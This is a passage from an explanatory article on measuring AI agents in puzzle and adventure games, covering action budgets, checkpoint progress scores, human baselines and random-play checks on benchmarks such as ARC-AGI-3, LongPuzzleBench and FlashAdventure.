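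Among newer models, the limit seems to matter most for slower and weaker agents. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran ten models on *LongPuzzleBench* twice, once with mouse and keyboard only and once with permission to write code as well. Code made play faster, so its effect was a little like that of a longer time limit. Kimi-k3 and Qwen3.8 Flash had each run out of time on eight tasks without code. With it, they solved 20 and 19 more levels, all on those tasks. GPT-6-Astra's pace rose from 15.1 to 24.9 levels per hour, but its success rate stayed at 91.7%. It had already solved 15 of the 16 tasks with mouse and keyboard, and playing faster didn't help it solve the last one, the hard version of a puzzle called Bolt Unscrew. Code can also help an agent find the right moves, so part of the gain for Kimi-k3 and Qwen3.8 Flash may have nothing to do with time.

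Action ceilings have also come to matter less on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Rodionov's agents with GPT-5.4 left between 45 and 92 of the 183 levels unsolved. With GPT-5.6-Sol, three of four sets of runs solved every level, each using between 7,758 and 10,111 actions. That averages 42 to 55 actions per level, well below the ceiling of 1,500. The games were public before the model came out, so it may have been trained on them, and the ceiling could matter again on games it has never seen.

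### Tight budgets and loose ones

A tight action budget makes a test less expensive to run and limits blind trial and error, which can beat an easy level given enough attempts. But it also penalises exploration. In a game without instructions, an agent can only learn the rules by trying actions, and some of them will be wrong. An agent that already knows the type of game can skip this stage, so a low limit favours prior knowledge, sometimes more than the tester intends.

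People also need room for error. The person in *LongPuzzleBench* took 2,500 presses and 52 restarts to finish the hard version of Bolt Unscrew, which no agent has finished. Across the easy and hard versions, 52 of that person's 69 attempts at a level reached a dead end. Under a budget of a few hundred actions, the only known success would have counted as a failure. On the fourth level, the person lost the first attempt in the same way as GPT-6-Astra, then changed the opening and cleared the level on the third try. GPT-6-Astra with code reached the same dead end in each of its first five attempts and cleared the level on the eighth. Without code, it reached the level with two minutes left, too late to show whether it could clear it.

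That last case is the best argument for a loose budget, because some abilities, such as recovering from a mistake or following a long plan, only show up late in a run. The argument weakens if the agent doesn't use the extra actions to change its approach. When Zhang and colleagues restarted boards that GPT-5.6 agents had lost, 79% of the retries in their main comparison ended in exactly the same dead end. For those agents, a budget ten times larger might well have cost ten times as much without raising the score.

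If money allows, it makes sense to set the limit high, record the action on which each run succeeds, and then report success at several smaller budgets. The tester should also report how many runs hit the limit and how many ended because the agent quit. If almost none hit it, as in *OpenGameEval*, the exact limit hardly affects the score. If many hit it while still making progress, as in *LongPuzzleBench*, the score depends partly on the limit. In both cases the tester has to choose the headline budget before anyone sees the results, because a tester who picks it afterwards can make either agent A or agent B the winner in Corridor.

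## Scoring partial progress with checkpoints

A success rate counts every run that falls short of the goal as a failure, no matter how far it got. In July 2025, *TextQuests* compared 18 language models on 25 text adventures from the 1980s. Without hints, no model finished a game, so all 18 had a success rate of zero. The share of checkpoints they reached, however, ranged from 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout to 31.2% for Grok 4.

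When neither of two agents finishes a game, telling them apart by completion rate can take many more runs. Suppose one agent finishes 1% of the time and the other 2% of the time. If each plays 20 runs, the chance that neither ever finishes is 0.99^20 × 0.98^20, or about 55%, although the second agent is twice as likely to finish a given run. Checkpoints let the tester compare how far the agents got in every run.

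Progress scores can't rank agents that nearly always finish. In the LongPuzzleBench tests of September 2026, six agents that could write code solved every level in the easiest tier of each game. Zhang and colleagues could still tell them apart on the harder tiers, where the agents solved between 56.8% and 90.0% of the levels.

### GameWorld's progress formula

Ouyang and colleagues use one formula for all 170 tasks in GameWorld:

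progress = (best score in the run − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

The score is a number taken from the game, such as coins or the current level, or a sum of several such numbers. The result is limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a task starts the player with 200 points and sets a target of 1,000. The agent reaches 600 and loses its last life. After the automatic restart, it reaches only 350 before its 100 actions run out. Its progress is (600 − 200) / (1,000 − 200) = 0.5, and the second attempt makes no difference. An agent that reached 1,100 would get 1. Without subtracting the starting score, the tester would give 0.2 to an agent that did nothing.

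In April 2026, the 18 pairings of model and interface averaged between 31% and 42% progress, with success rates between 12% and 21%. It would be easy to conclude that a typical run got a third of the way or more, but a successful run counts as 1 in the average and pulls it up. If S is the success rate and F is the average progress of the failed runs, average progress is

P = S + (1 − S) × F

Solving for F gives (P − S) / (1 − S):

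| Player | Success rate | Average progress | Average progress of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2% | 41.9% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 40.6% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.4% | 30.6% | 21% |
| Human novice | 55.3% | 64.1% | 20% |
| Human expert | 77.1% | 82.6% | 24% |

In failed runs, both agents and people covered between a fifth and roughly a quarter of the distance, although the people failed far fewer tasks and probably harder ones. Most of the difference in their average progress therefore comes from finished tasks, which the success rate already counts. Progress scores add more information when nobody finishes. In GameWorld's simulation games, four of the agents that chose from named moves had a success rate of zero, but their progress ranged from 3.5% to 10.0%.

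### Choosing the checkpoints

*FlashAdventure* (2025) is a benchmark of 34 old browser games, mostly detective stories and escape rooms, that people can finish in an hour or two. To make the checkpoints, an annotator listed important items and events from a full walkthrough of each game, then removed any that a player could do without. This took 10 to 15 minutes per game. Three authors independently reviewed the walkthroughs and kept only the checkpoints they agreed on.

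Most lists have between 4 and 12 checkpoints, and the average is 6.7. The longest list, for the escape game Crimson Room, has 14: 13 items to collect and the escape itself. A detective game about a murder in a tea shop has six, five for finding the suspects and one for accusing the culprit. In other games, the checkpoints are signs that a puzzle has been solved, such as a guard having left a museum or a fence being open. The dating and management games are harder to divide into checkpoints, so the benchmark divides the score shown in the game by the highest score a player can get.

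The text adventures in *TextQuests* also keep score, but the benchmark does not use those scores. The games' designers often gave points for exploring or to make the game worth replaying, and The Witness has as many as 30 different endings, so points are a poor measure of how close a player is to finishing. Instead, *TextQuests* labels the puzzles and events required to finish each game. An agent's progress in a game is the highest percentage of these it reaches within 500 steps, and its overall score is the unweighted average across the 25 games.

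Epoch AI's test on Earthborne Rangers has 21 objectives, including completing missions and unlocking rewards. The score therefore counts achievements rather than measuring progress toward a single ending.

In a puzzle, the tester can calculate partial credit from the board. Maze Paint asks the player to slide a ball over every open cell, and Zhang and colleagues measure progress as (painted cells − 1) / (open cells − 1), because the starting cell is already painted. With 31 of 41 cells painted, progress is 30/40 = 0.75. Other puzzles need more judgement. In Bolt Unscrew, the player moves screws to free a pile of boards. A board that has left the screen counts as 1, and a board that has come loose but not yet left counts as a half, although that value doesn't follow from the game's rules.

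### Detecting a checkpoint

VideoGameBench detects checkpoints by comparing the agent's screen with still frames from walkthrough videos. It matches them with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when an image changes little, and measures progress by how far into the video the matching frame appears. This doesn't require access to the game's code, so it works on old commercial games. However, it can miss a checkpoint if the agent arrives with a different character on screen or a menu open, and it can accept the wrong scene if two places look alike. If Corridor's screen didn't show what the player was carrying, it would look the same at the locked door whether or not the agent had the key.

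*FlashAdventure* has a second agent inspect the game after the first has finished playing. This judge, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has the list of checkpoints and continues from the final state, clicking around to see what the player achieved. In the tea-shop game, for example, it opens the detective's notebook and counts the suspects. It agreed with human judges in 282 of 300 test cases, or 94%. Twelve of its 18 errors came from six games, all of which involve counting collected items or hidden objects. *FlashAdventure* acknowledges that the method suits fast action games less well, because the game state has to hold still while the judge looks around.

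In 11 of the games, the judge goes through the checkpoints in order and stops at the first one it can't confirm. An agent that has reached the first, second and fourth of five checkpoints therefore gets 2/5. If the judge mistakenly answered "no" on the first checkpoint, a perfect run would score zero.

GameWorld measures progress by reading values from the running game. Ouyang and colleagues added code to each game that passes values such as lives, coins and coordinates to the evaluator. There are 233 values in all, or about seven per game. The readings are exact, and the same state always gets the same score, so this is the best of the three methods when the tester has access to the game's code. The remaining errors come from the choice of values. For example, distance travelled to the right measures progress well in a platform level until the path turns back to the left.

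### Results from 2025, and where agents are now

*TextQuests* ran every model twice, once with and once without the official hint booklets that the publisher used to sell. The booklets contain graded and often cryptic hints rather than full solutions. Four of the models from July 2025 show how differently the two measures can behave:

| Model | Progress without hints | Games finished | Progress with hints | Games finished |
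|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.4% | 0 | 60.5% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 15.1% | 0 | 29.8% | 1 |

With hints, GPT-4.1 made more progress than Qwen 3 Thinking, but only Qwen 3 Thinking finished a game. An agent can get a high average by getting partway through many games, so progress doesn't always predict which agent will finish one. GPT-5 later beat all four in both settings.

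A similar test in *FlashAdventure* shows how checkpoints can reveal what kind of help an agent needs. Without hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one checkpoint of the tea-shop game in 1,000 steps. When given the game's subtasks one by one, it reached all six checkpoints in 758 steps. With the same kind of help in an escape game set in a computer office, it missed the first checkpoint because it couldn't work out the patterns in the puzzles.

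The best agents in *FlashAdventure* finished two of the 34 games. Two weaker agents, which used the same harness with different models, finished none and reached 4.56% and 6.59% of the checkpoints. One extra checkpoint in a game that has six raises an agent's average by 1/(6 × 34), or about half a percentage point, so the gap between the two weaker agents amounts to roughly four checkpoints across the benchmark. Each agent played each game only once, so a few lucky clicks could account for that gap.

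People finished 97% of the games when they could play as long as they liked. Within the agents' limit of 1,000 steps, they finished only 51% of the games but reached 79% of the checkpoints. The limit therefore explains some of why the agents fall short of a perfect score, but very little of why they score lower than people.

Checkpoints can also be too far apart to help. In May 2025, the best model on VideoGameBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed an average of 0.48% of each game. With an average that low, an agent must be missing even the first checkpoint in most games, so agents again tie at zero in those games.

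These models are all out of date. By September 2026, GPT-6-Astra had averaged 94.8% on LongPuzzleBench's most detailed progress measure using only mouse and keyboard. Benchmark designers now have to worry about scores near 100% as well as near zero.

### Where progress scores go wrong

Checkpoints are rarely equally hard. The two hidden-object games in *FlashAdventure* each have 12 checkpoints, one for every object in the opening scene, and a person finished one of these games in 55 steps. An escape game set in a video studio has four checkpoints, and three people took an average of 2,061 steps to finish it. That is about five steps of human play per checkpoint in the hidden-object game and about 515 in the escape game. Both games count equally in the final average.

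Checkpoints within a game also vary in difficulty. One person playing the tea-shop mystery had identified all five suspects after 686 steps and named the murderer after 718. Naming the murderer earns as much credit as identifying a suspect, but it took only 32 steps, and a random guess among the five would be right one time in five. In Maze Paint, by contrast, the last few cells are the hardest to reach, so painting 80% of the board can take much less than 80% of the work.

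The tester can give harder parts more weight. ARC-AGI-3 gives later levels more weight, and VideoGameBench uses when a checkpoint appears in a walkthrough video. Video time is an imperfect guide to difficulty, since a long conversation can take as much time as a difficult puzzle.

A list based on a walkthrough can also penalise an agent that finds another way. Suppose an agent could break Corridor's door by walking into it ten times, and so reach the exit without picking up the key. Counting its checkpoints would give 0.75, and a judge that stopped at the first missing one would give 0, although the agent won. The safest rule is to give full credit to any run that reaches the goal. *FlashAdventure* and *TextQuests* reduce the problem by trying to include only what every successful player must do, but they can't rule out a route that nobody has thought of.

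Tests also differ in when they measure progress. GameWorld and *TextQuests* score the best progress reached at any point in a run, while *FlashAdventure* scores the state of the game at the end. In run 3 of Corridor, the agent opened the door three times and ran into the blade each time, so its best progress was 0.5. If it spent its last 12 actions the way it began each earlier attempt, it ended the run on square 7 holding the key, which is worth 0.25 when only the final state counts.

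Keeping the best score is fairer to an agent that goes back on purpose. In *TextQuests*, agents can return to any earlier step, and after 500 steps this option had improved progress for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than 10%. Using the final score would discourage agents from going back. But the best score doesn't show whether an agent that reached 0.9 held its position or then lost everything. That difference matters for an agent that people might trust with real work, and a tester can easily report both the best and final scores.

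The most serious fault is that a score can rise even as winning becomes impossible. In Corridor, an agent standing at the door with the key has 0.25, and so does an agent that has just wasted the key on the cupboard. On a hard level of Bolt Unscrew, GPT-5.6-Sol and a known solution both removed four of the 24 boards in three moves, which gave each 17% progress, but the agent then filled the last free holes and left itself with no legal move. Agents reached a dead end in 173 of 439 attempts at levels of that game.

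In small puzzles, a tester could use exhaustive search to find when a position becomes unsolvable, and give no credit for anything the agent does after that. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of search to determine whether each board that players reached in another game, Nut and Bolt, could still be solved. In a large adventure game the search would be far too big, so the tester has to accept that some of the progress leads nowhere.

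### Chained levels

When a game has several levels, the tester also has to decide whether to score each level or the whole chain. In LongPuzzleBench, the agent must solve each level to reach the next. Zhang and colleagues report completion in three ways. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent solves every level. Level completion is the share of levels solved, and fine-grained progress adds partial credit for the level where the run stopped.

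If an agent solves seven of ten Maze Paint levels and covers 60% of the eighth, its success is 0, its level completion is 0.7 and its fine-grained progress is (7 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.76. The choice of metric can change how two models compare. UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, two small models trained to operate screens, finished no tasks. UI-TARS solved 5.5% of the levels and Qwen solved 1.1%, but their fine-grained progress was nearly equal, at 6.6% and 6.4%.

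All three measures average the tasks within each game, then average the six games. GPT-6-Astra completed 15 of the 16 tasks (93.75%), but its success rate was 91.7% because the task it failed is one of only two in its game and therefore counts for a twelfth of the score instead of a sixteenth.

Level completion gives zero for levels the agent never reached, even though it might have solved some of them easily. For the ten general-purpose models, unreached levels made up roughly two thirds to four fifths of the shortfall from a perfect score. A fourth measure, the *level pass rate*, leaves these levels out by dividing the number of levels solved by the number reached. In the Maze Paint example, it is 7/8, or 87.5%.

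A high pass rate per level can still mean a low chance of finishing a long chain. If an agent passes each level with probability p, and the levels are independent, its chance of passing n in a row is p^n. Kimi-k3 passed 92.6% of the levels it reached on the eight ten-level tasks. By this formula it should finish about 46% of the tasks (0.926^10), and it finished four of the eight.

The close match is mostly luck, because the levels are far from independent. Kimi-k3 solved 50 of the 54 levels it reached. It solved all 30 on the three easy tasks and 20 of 24, or 83%, on the five medium and hard ones. Applied to each group separately, the formula predicts three finished chains among the easy tasks and 5 × 0.83^10, or about 0.8, among the others. The actual figures were three and one. Kimi-k3 was reliable on easy chains and usually failed on harder ones, but its overall pass rate suggests an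 even chance on every chain.

The levels also share a one-hour time limit. Kimi-k3 never quit early, so all four of its failures came when the hour ran out. An agent that is slow on the fourth level has less time for the fifth, so it can fail the fifth even if it would have solved it by starting there.

The same multiplication can turn small differences between agents into large ones. GPT-6-Sol had a level pass rate of 95.4% and GPT-5.6-Sol had 91.7%, a gap of 3.7 percentage points, but their success rates were 82.8% and 71.1%, a gap of 11.7 points. If every task had ten independent levels, the formula would predict success rates of 62% and 42%, a gap of 20 points. The real success rates are higher partly because many tasks are shorter or easier.

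GPT-6-Sol completed 13 tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol completed 11. The 11.7-point gap in their success rates comes entirely from two tasks, one in Nut and Bolt and the hard version of Color Connect. Color Connect has only two tasks, so that result alone accounts for 8.3 points. Neither agent finished the hard version of Maze Paint, but GPT-5.6-Sol completed nine levels and GPT-6-Sol completed seven. Each agent attempted each task only once. If GPT-5.6-Sol had also finished the hard Color Connect task, the gap in success rates would have been 3.3 points.

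## Checking that people can solve the game and chance cannot

Before any agent plays a game, a tester can check that people who have never seen it can finish it and that a program choosing random inputs almost never does. These checks make it less likely that every agent scores zero because the game is impossible rather than very hard, or that an agent wins by chance rather than by working out the rules.

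### What a human win rules out

Corridor could be unwinnable for several reasons. A bug might keep the door shut even when the player has the key. The designer might have made the door open only after the player waits three times on square 3, which nothing in the game suggests. Or the tester might have set a budget of 19 actions for a level whose shortest solution takes 20. In each case, even the best agent would have a success rate of zero.

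A designer who plays through the game would find the bug but miss the unfair rule, because the designer already knows the rule. If a newcomer reaches the exit, the door works and a person can discover how to get there. To check the action budget, the tester also has to count the newcomer's actions.

Software can do some of the checking. Zhang and colleagues checked every released level of LongPuzzleBench by hand, and a solver program found the shortest solution to each of the 30 Maze Paint levels. Those solutions total 88 slides on the easy tier, 140 on the medium and 217 on the hard. The person who played the benchmark made 128, 238 and 476 presses on the same tiers, a few of them in menus. The solver shows that the levels can be solved, but the person, who solved all of them, would have run out of presses under a budget equal to the solver's count.

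Outside knowledge may still help in a game that newcomers can win. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games. In 37 of 144 completed plays (26%), the player drew on something from outside the game. One took an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea. Agents drew on outside knowledge about as often, and one likened a game to peg solitaire. The games need no specialist training, but someone who has played many puzzle games may have an advantage.

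### How ARC-AGI-3 tests its games on the public

ARC Prize ran 90-minute test sessions three days a week at a center in San Francisco, where members of the public played a series of candidate games. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players got the same short prompt and list of available actions as the agents, and nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing to them. They had one attempt at each game and couldn't return to a finished level. The organisers prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30.

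Participants received between $115 and $140 for the session, plus $5 for every game they solved. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people, working independently, finished all its levels. If a game did not meet this requirement, its developer watched replays to see where people got stuck, then revised it.

ARC Prize couldn't use plays from its website as a human baseline, although it had plenty of them and testing people in person is expensive. In the month after it released three preview games in July 2025, more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that someone might have played anonymously before logging in, so a recorded first play might not be *first-run play*, meaning play by someone who has never seen the game.

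*ARC-AGI-3* reports an in-person study of 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games, totaling 427.9 hours of play. The finished benchmark has 135 games. The paper also says that ten people tried each game, but the totals average about seven attempts per candidate. Part of the gap may arise because the paper doesn't count sessions of 30 actions or fewer as attempts.

The paper gives the number of participants as 486 and the blog post as 458, and neither explains the difference. The larger number might include people whose sessions ARC Prize later excluded, but that is a guess. The discrepancy doesn't affect the solve rates below, because they come from a list of plays.

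The excluded sessions belonged to a small group who rushed through the games and dropped hard ones in favour of easy ones. ARC Prize thinks they misunderstood the incentive, but they may have understood it, since people who are paid per solved task within a fixed time earn most by skipping whatever looks difficult. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed updated* makes this point about the previous benchmark in the series, where participants were also paid per solved task within a fixed 90 minutes.

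The playing times suggest that the problem extended beyond the excluded group. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended in less than 5.9 minutes, well before the 20-minute prompt, while the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. Many players who failed had probably given up, and some might have won if they had been paid more to keep trying. Excluding the rushed sessions raises the measured solve rate and the temptation to skip hard games lowers it, but nobody has measured the size of either effect.

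### Three meanings of "100% solvable"

ARC Prize's central claim is that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. This is true in the sense that at least two people finished each game. A reader could also take it to mean that a typical person finishes a typical game, or that people can finish within the number of actions an agent gets, but each of those claims needs separate evidence.

For the typical person, the best evidence is the table that ARC Prize published for the 25 public games. These are some of its rows, with the totals for the whole table:

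| Game | Plays | Solves | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

People who played one of these games therefore finished it less than half the time. The unusual number of plays of lp85 lowers the overall rate slightly, and the average is 45% if every game counts equally. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished. The private games, on which ARC Prize bases its official scores, are harder for both people and AI, so the human completion rate on them is probably lower.

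However, a solve rate does not measure how far the other players got. Five of the public games have exactly ten plays each, and the table lists every result for those games. People finished the game in 28 of these 50 plays (56%), but they completed 243 of the 340 levels (71%). Even bp35 is less difficult than its two solves suggest, since its ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels, and four of them failed only on the last.

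The earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, shows that a listed human score of 100% can be far above the average person's score. Its tasks are static puzzles rather than games, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes a similar admission rule. At least two people had to solve each task, out of nine or ten who tried on average, so the leaderboard listed the human panel at 100%. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, however, ARC Prize put the average person's score at 66%. The LessWrong post calculates 53% at most for the tasks used to rank AI models on the leaderboard, because about 4.8 people solved each one.

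A forum user called momom2 raised the same objection to ARC-AGI-3, calling the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose measures that would produce a striking gap. Working from the published graphs with Claude's help, momom2 guessed that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. The AI figure is now out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the semi-private games in September 2026, which is well below the 100% given for people but near the middle of momom2's range for the average person.

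The claim about budgets is harder to check for ARC-AGI-3 because its human players had a limit on time but not on actions. At least half the people who finished a level used no more than the median number of actions, so the agents' limit of five times the median would have left them actions to spare. The solve counts don't show whether the people who never finished ran out of ideas, patience or time. A budget can make a large difference, since people in *FlashAdventure* finished only about half as many games under the agents' limit as without one.

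### What one, two or ten players can show

Ouyang and colleagues had two students play GameWorld within the agents' budget. The student who had never seen the games or tasks succeeded on 94 of 170 tasks (55.3%), so more than half the tasks are possible within the budget even for an unprepared player. LongPuzzleBench had one human player, who solved all 16 tasks.

LongPuzzleBench's human player had no limit on actions and used a median of 204 presses per task, about twice GameWorld's budget. We therefore cannot conclude from the human results, 55% on GameWorld and 100% on LongPuzzleBench, that LongPuzzleBench is easier for people or that its player was better.

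Using many tasks does not make up for testing few people. GameWorld's 170 tasks give a fairly good estimate of how well one student plays, but little information about how well another would. The better prepared of its two students succeeded on 77.1% of the tasks, 22 points more than the other. Because each condition had only one person, the results can't show how much of that gap comes from preparation and how much from talent.

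The same problem affects comparisons with agents. On the hardest Nut and Bolt puzzle, GPT-6-Astra needed 65 moves that changed the board, while LongPuzzleBench's human player needed 431 and restarted 17 times. On the hard version of Bolt Unscrew, the person did far better than any agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that this contrast between the two puzzles comes from one person's play. Someone else might have found Nut and Bolt easy.

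One player is enough to show that a task is possible. To estimate how many people can do it, the tester needs a sample, and even ten people leave a wide margin. The table gives standard 95% intervals, which cover the solve rates that fit each result reasonably well:

| Result | Solve rates that fit |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 3% to 100% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 2 of 14 (bp35) | 2% to 43% |
| 6 of 12 (tr87) | 21% to 79% |
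| 10 of 10 (r11l) | 69% to 100% |

The intervals for bp35 and r11l don't overlap, so bp35 is harder to finish. For most pairs of games in the middle of the list, ten or so players are too few to show which is harder. The intervals also assume that the players are a random sample of the public, but these players came to a testing center in San Francisco for money.

Small samples also let some very hard tasks through. The LessWrong post points out that if only one person in nine can solve a task, two of nine testers will sometimes solve it anyway. With ARC-AGI-3's rule of two in ten, the chance that a game passes is

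1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9

where p is the share of people who can finish it. If p is 10%, the game has a 26% chance of passing. At 20% the chance is 62%, and at 40% it is 95%. A game that fails can also come back after revision and try again with new players. This doesn't undermine the claim that people can finish every game, because two people really did. But with hundreds of candidates, some games probably got in because the right two people happened to turn up that day.

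### When only the finishers count

ARC-AGI-3 compares an agent with a *human baseline*, which is based only on people who finished the level. ARC Prize ranks these people by how many actions they took and uses the middle person's count, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of people is even. It previously used the second-best player's count. The baseline affects both the agent's score and its action budget.

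Suppose ten people try a level. Four finish it, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions, and the other six give up after 60 or more. The baseline is 40, which fairly describes a typical finisher, but most of the group didn't finish. The six unfinished attempts are censored, like runs that use up a budget. If they counted, the median would be above 60, but its exact value would be unknown.

The number of players also falls as the game goes on. In sp80, seven of the twelve players completed level 2, five completed level 4, three completed level 5 and two completed level 6. The baseline for the last level is therefore set by the slower of two people. Later levels carry the most weight in the score, so the most important baselines are often based on the fewest players.

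This can make an agent look as if it gets worse during a game when it doesn't. Suppose ten people play a game with two equally hard levels. Four of them are quick and take 20 actions on each level. The other six take 40 on the first level and then drop out. The baseline is then 40 actions on the first level and 20 on the second. An agent that takes 40 actions on each level matches the baseline on the first and takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the second.

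The bias probably makes most baselines stricter, because a time limit removes slow players. It may not always do so, because someone who uses few actions can also lose patience and drop out, and when only two people finish, the rule picks the slower one. ARC Prize can't avoid the problem by including everyone, because a person who never finished has no action count to include. It can report the share of people who finished each level next to the baseline, and the published replays contain enough data to calculate that share for the public games.

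Liu and colleagues also kept only successful plays. They recruited paid participants online and gave them ten minutes to beat a practice game. Only those who beat it were assigned three games, with up to an hour for each, and giving up on one ended the session. The published set has 144 completed plays by 64 people, but it can't be used to calculate a solve rate because it leaves out the failures.

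The participants' action counts would also make a poor baseline. The instructions asked them to explain their thoughts in detail and told them that speed mattered less, and the completed plays average about 950 actions each. The study does provide independent evidence that people outside ARC Prize's own sessions can finish all 25 public games.

### What random play can win

*ARC-AGI-3* describes several runs of random inputs that test whether chance alone can beat a game. The shortest lasts up to 50,000 steps and should not beat any level. Another lasts a million steps and must not beat any level after the first. A further million-step run covers all levels and is also meant to expose crashes, impossible screens and other faults that people might never trigger.

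The first level of each game is a tutorial, and the designers accept that random play may sometimes win it. The 50,000-step rule, read literally, does not allow this, so ARC Prize presumably applies it loosely to first levels.

A random run only samples what can happen, so ARC Prize's software also builds a *state graph*, a map of every position it can reach in a level. It starts from the opening position, tries each available action and records where that leads. If two routes end in the same position, it records that position only once. It continues until the map is complete or it reaches a limit on time or size. The software can use a complete map to calculate the exact chance that random play wins, and an incomplete one to set bounds on that chance.

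The calculation uses the fact that the chance of winning from a position is the average of the chances from the positions that the next random action can lead to. Suppose a level has a deadly pit on square 0 and the exit on square 10, and the player starts on square 1 and moves left or right at random. The chance of winning is 0 at the pit and 1 at the exit, and on every square between them it is the average of the chances on the two neighbouring squares. It therefore rises by a tenth per square, so the player has a 1 in 10 chance of winning from the start.

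ARC Prize's limit for wins by random play is 1 in 10,000. Random play wins the first level of ls20, one of the public games, once in 355 plays on average, but ARC Prize allows this because the level is a tutorial.

Once in 355 may sound negligible, but it stops being so if the program can keep trying. The chance of at least one win in n independent plays is

1 − (354/355)^n

The chance that at least one random play solves ls20's first level passes one half at 246 plays and 90% at 817. For a level that random play solves once in 10,000 tries, the most the limit allows, reaching one half takes 6,932 plays. If each random play of ls20's first level lasted 100 actions, 246 plays would use 24,600 actions. A budget of five times the human median would end the run long before then, so the limit on actions and the limit on chance both make a lucky solution less likely.

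By the same arithmetic, a million random steps aren't enough by themselves. If plays last 100 actions, a million steps contain 10,000 plays. If random play wins a level once in 5,000 plays on average, twice as often as the limit allows, there is still about a 14% chance of no wins in all 10,000 plays. The state graph is the better check when the level is small enough to map.

### How search led the 2025 preview contest

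ARC Prize introduced these checks after a contest in which agents with little understanding of the games did best. It ran from July 18 to August 19, 2025, on the three preview games and three private ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* states the aim as completing the most levels across the private games. Of 12 submissions, ARC Prize tested eight and listed these seven:

| Agent | Method | Levels | Actions | Actions per completed level | Efficiency score |
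|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Random play guided by a neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 14,220 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | State graph and rules | 13 | 109,108 | 8,393 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | State graph | 12 | 278,158 | 23,180 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play with rules | 11 | 39,881 | 3,626 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 2,378 | 8.04% |
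| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 1,445 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 1 | 79 | 79 | 3.70% |

The four agents that completed the most levels all relied on search. StochasticGoose, from Tufa Labs, learned to predict which inputs would change the picture. In vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it learned what was clickable. It could succeed without identifying a game's aim, because enough effective clicks would sometimes complete a level.

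The entries rank differently on the efficiency score, which compares their action counts with those of people. Fluxonian moves up from fifth to second. Tomas Engine completed one level in 79 actions, yet it scores slightly higher than Explore It Till You Solve It, which completed twelve levels in 278,158 actions. ARC Prize conceded that some of the preview games were too susceptible to random search and that a program could beat them without reasoning.

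The contest made it easier to win by chance because it allowed an agent up to 96,000 steps per game. If each play lasted 100 actions, an agent would get 960 plays, and random play would have a 93% chance of winning a level as easy as the first one in ls20.

The developer of the third-placed agent later compared the methods on equal terms in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025). Each agent was limited to 4,000 actions per game, about as many as Fluxonian had managed. Random play completed six levels of the private games, one more than Fluxonian, which used GPT-4.1, a leading language model at the time. The random result is the median of five runs and Fluxonian's is from a single run, so the one-level difference means little, but the language model showed no clear advantage over chance.

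Small additions to random play greatly increased the number of levels completed. The program completed three levels of the public games when it clicked on arbitrary points and seven when it clicked on distinct coloured shapes. The full agent also kept a map of the positions it had seen and always took the shortest route to an action it hadn't tried. It completed 19 levels across all six games within 4,000 actions per game, and a median of 30 out of 52 with the contest's full time limit.

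These results show that the random-play check can miss levels that can be won without understanding the game. Random clicks may have a tiny chance of beating a level, while a program that clicks only on shapes and never repeats itself has a much larger one, even though it also has no information about the game's aim. A tester who wants to rule out such wins should run a simple search agent as well as a random one.

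The action budget closes much of this gap. In vc33, Rudakov and colleagues' agent typically needed 9 actions for the first level and 7 for the second, but about 69,000 for the sixth. Under a limit tied to human play, it would have passed the easy opening levels but run out of actions on the sixth. Five times the human baseline is at most 2,890 actions on any public level.

Agents have since done far better under stricter conditions. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The games and the scoring have changed since the preview, so the rise from 12.58% doesn't measure the team's progress exactly. But the rise is much too large to come from luck on tutorial levels, because an agent that completes only the first of six levels can earn at most 1/21 (about 5%) of a game's credit.

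## Scoring action efficiency against people

A tester needs a baseline to score action efficiency. Robot navigation researchers used the shortest possible route, and ARC Prize later used the number of actions people take.

### From path length to human action counts

Anderson and colleagues define Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL, as

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

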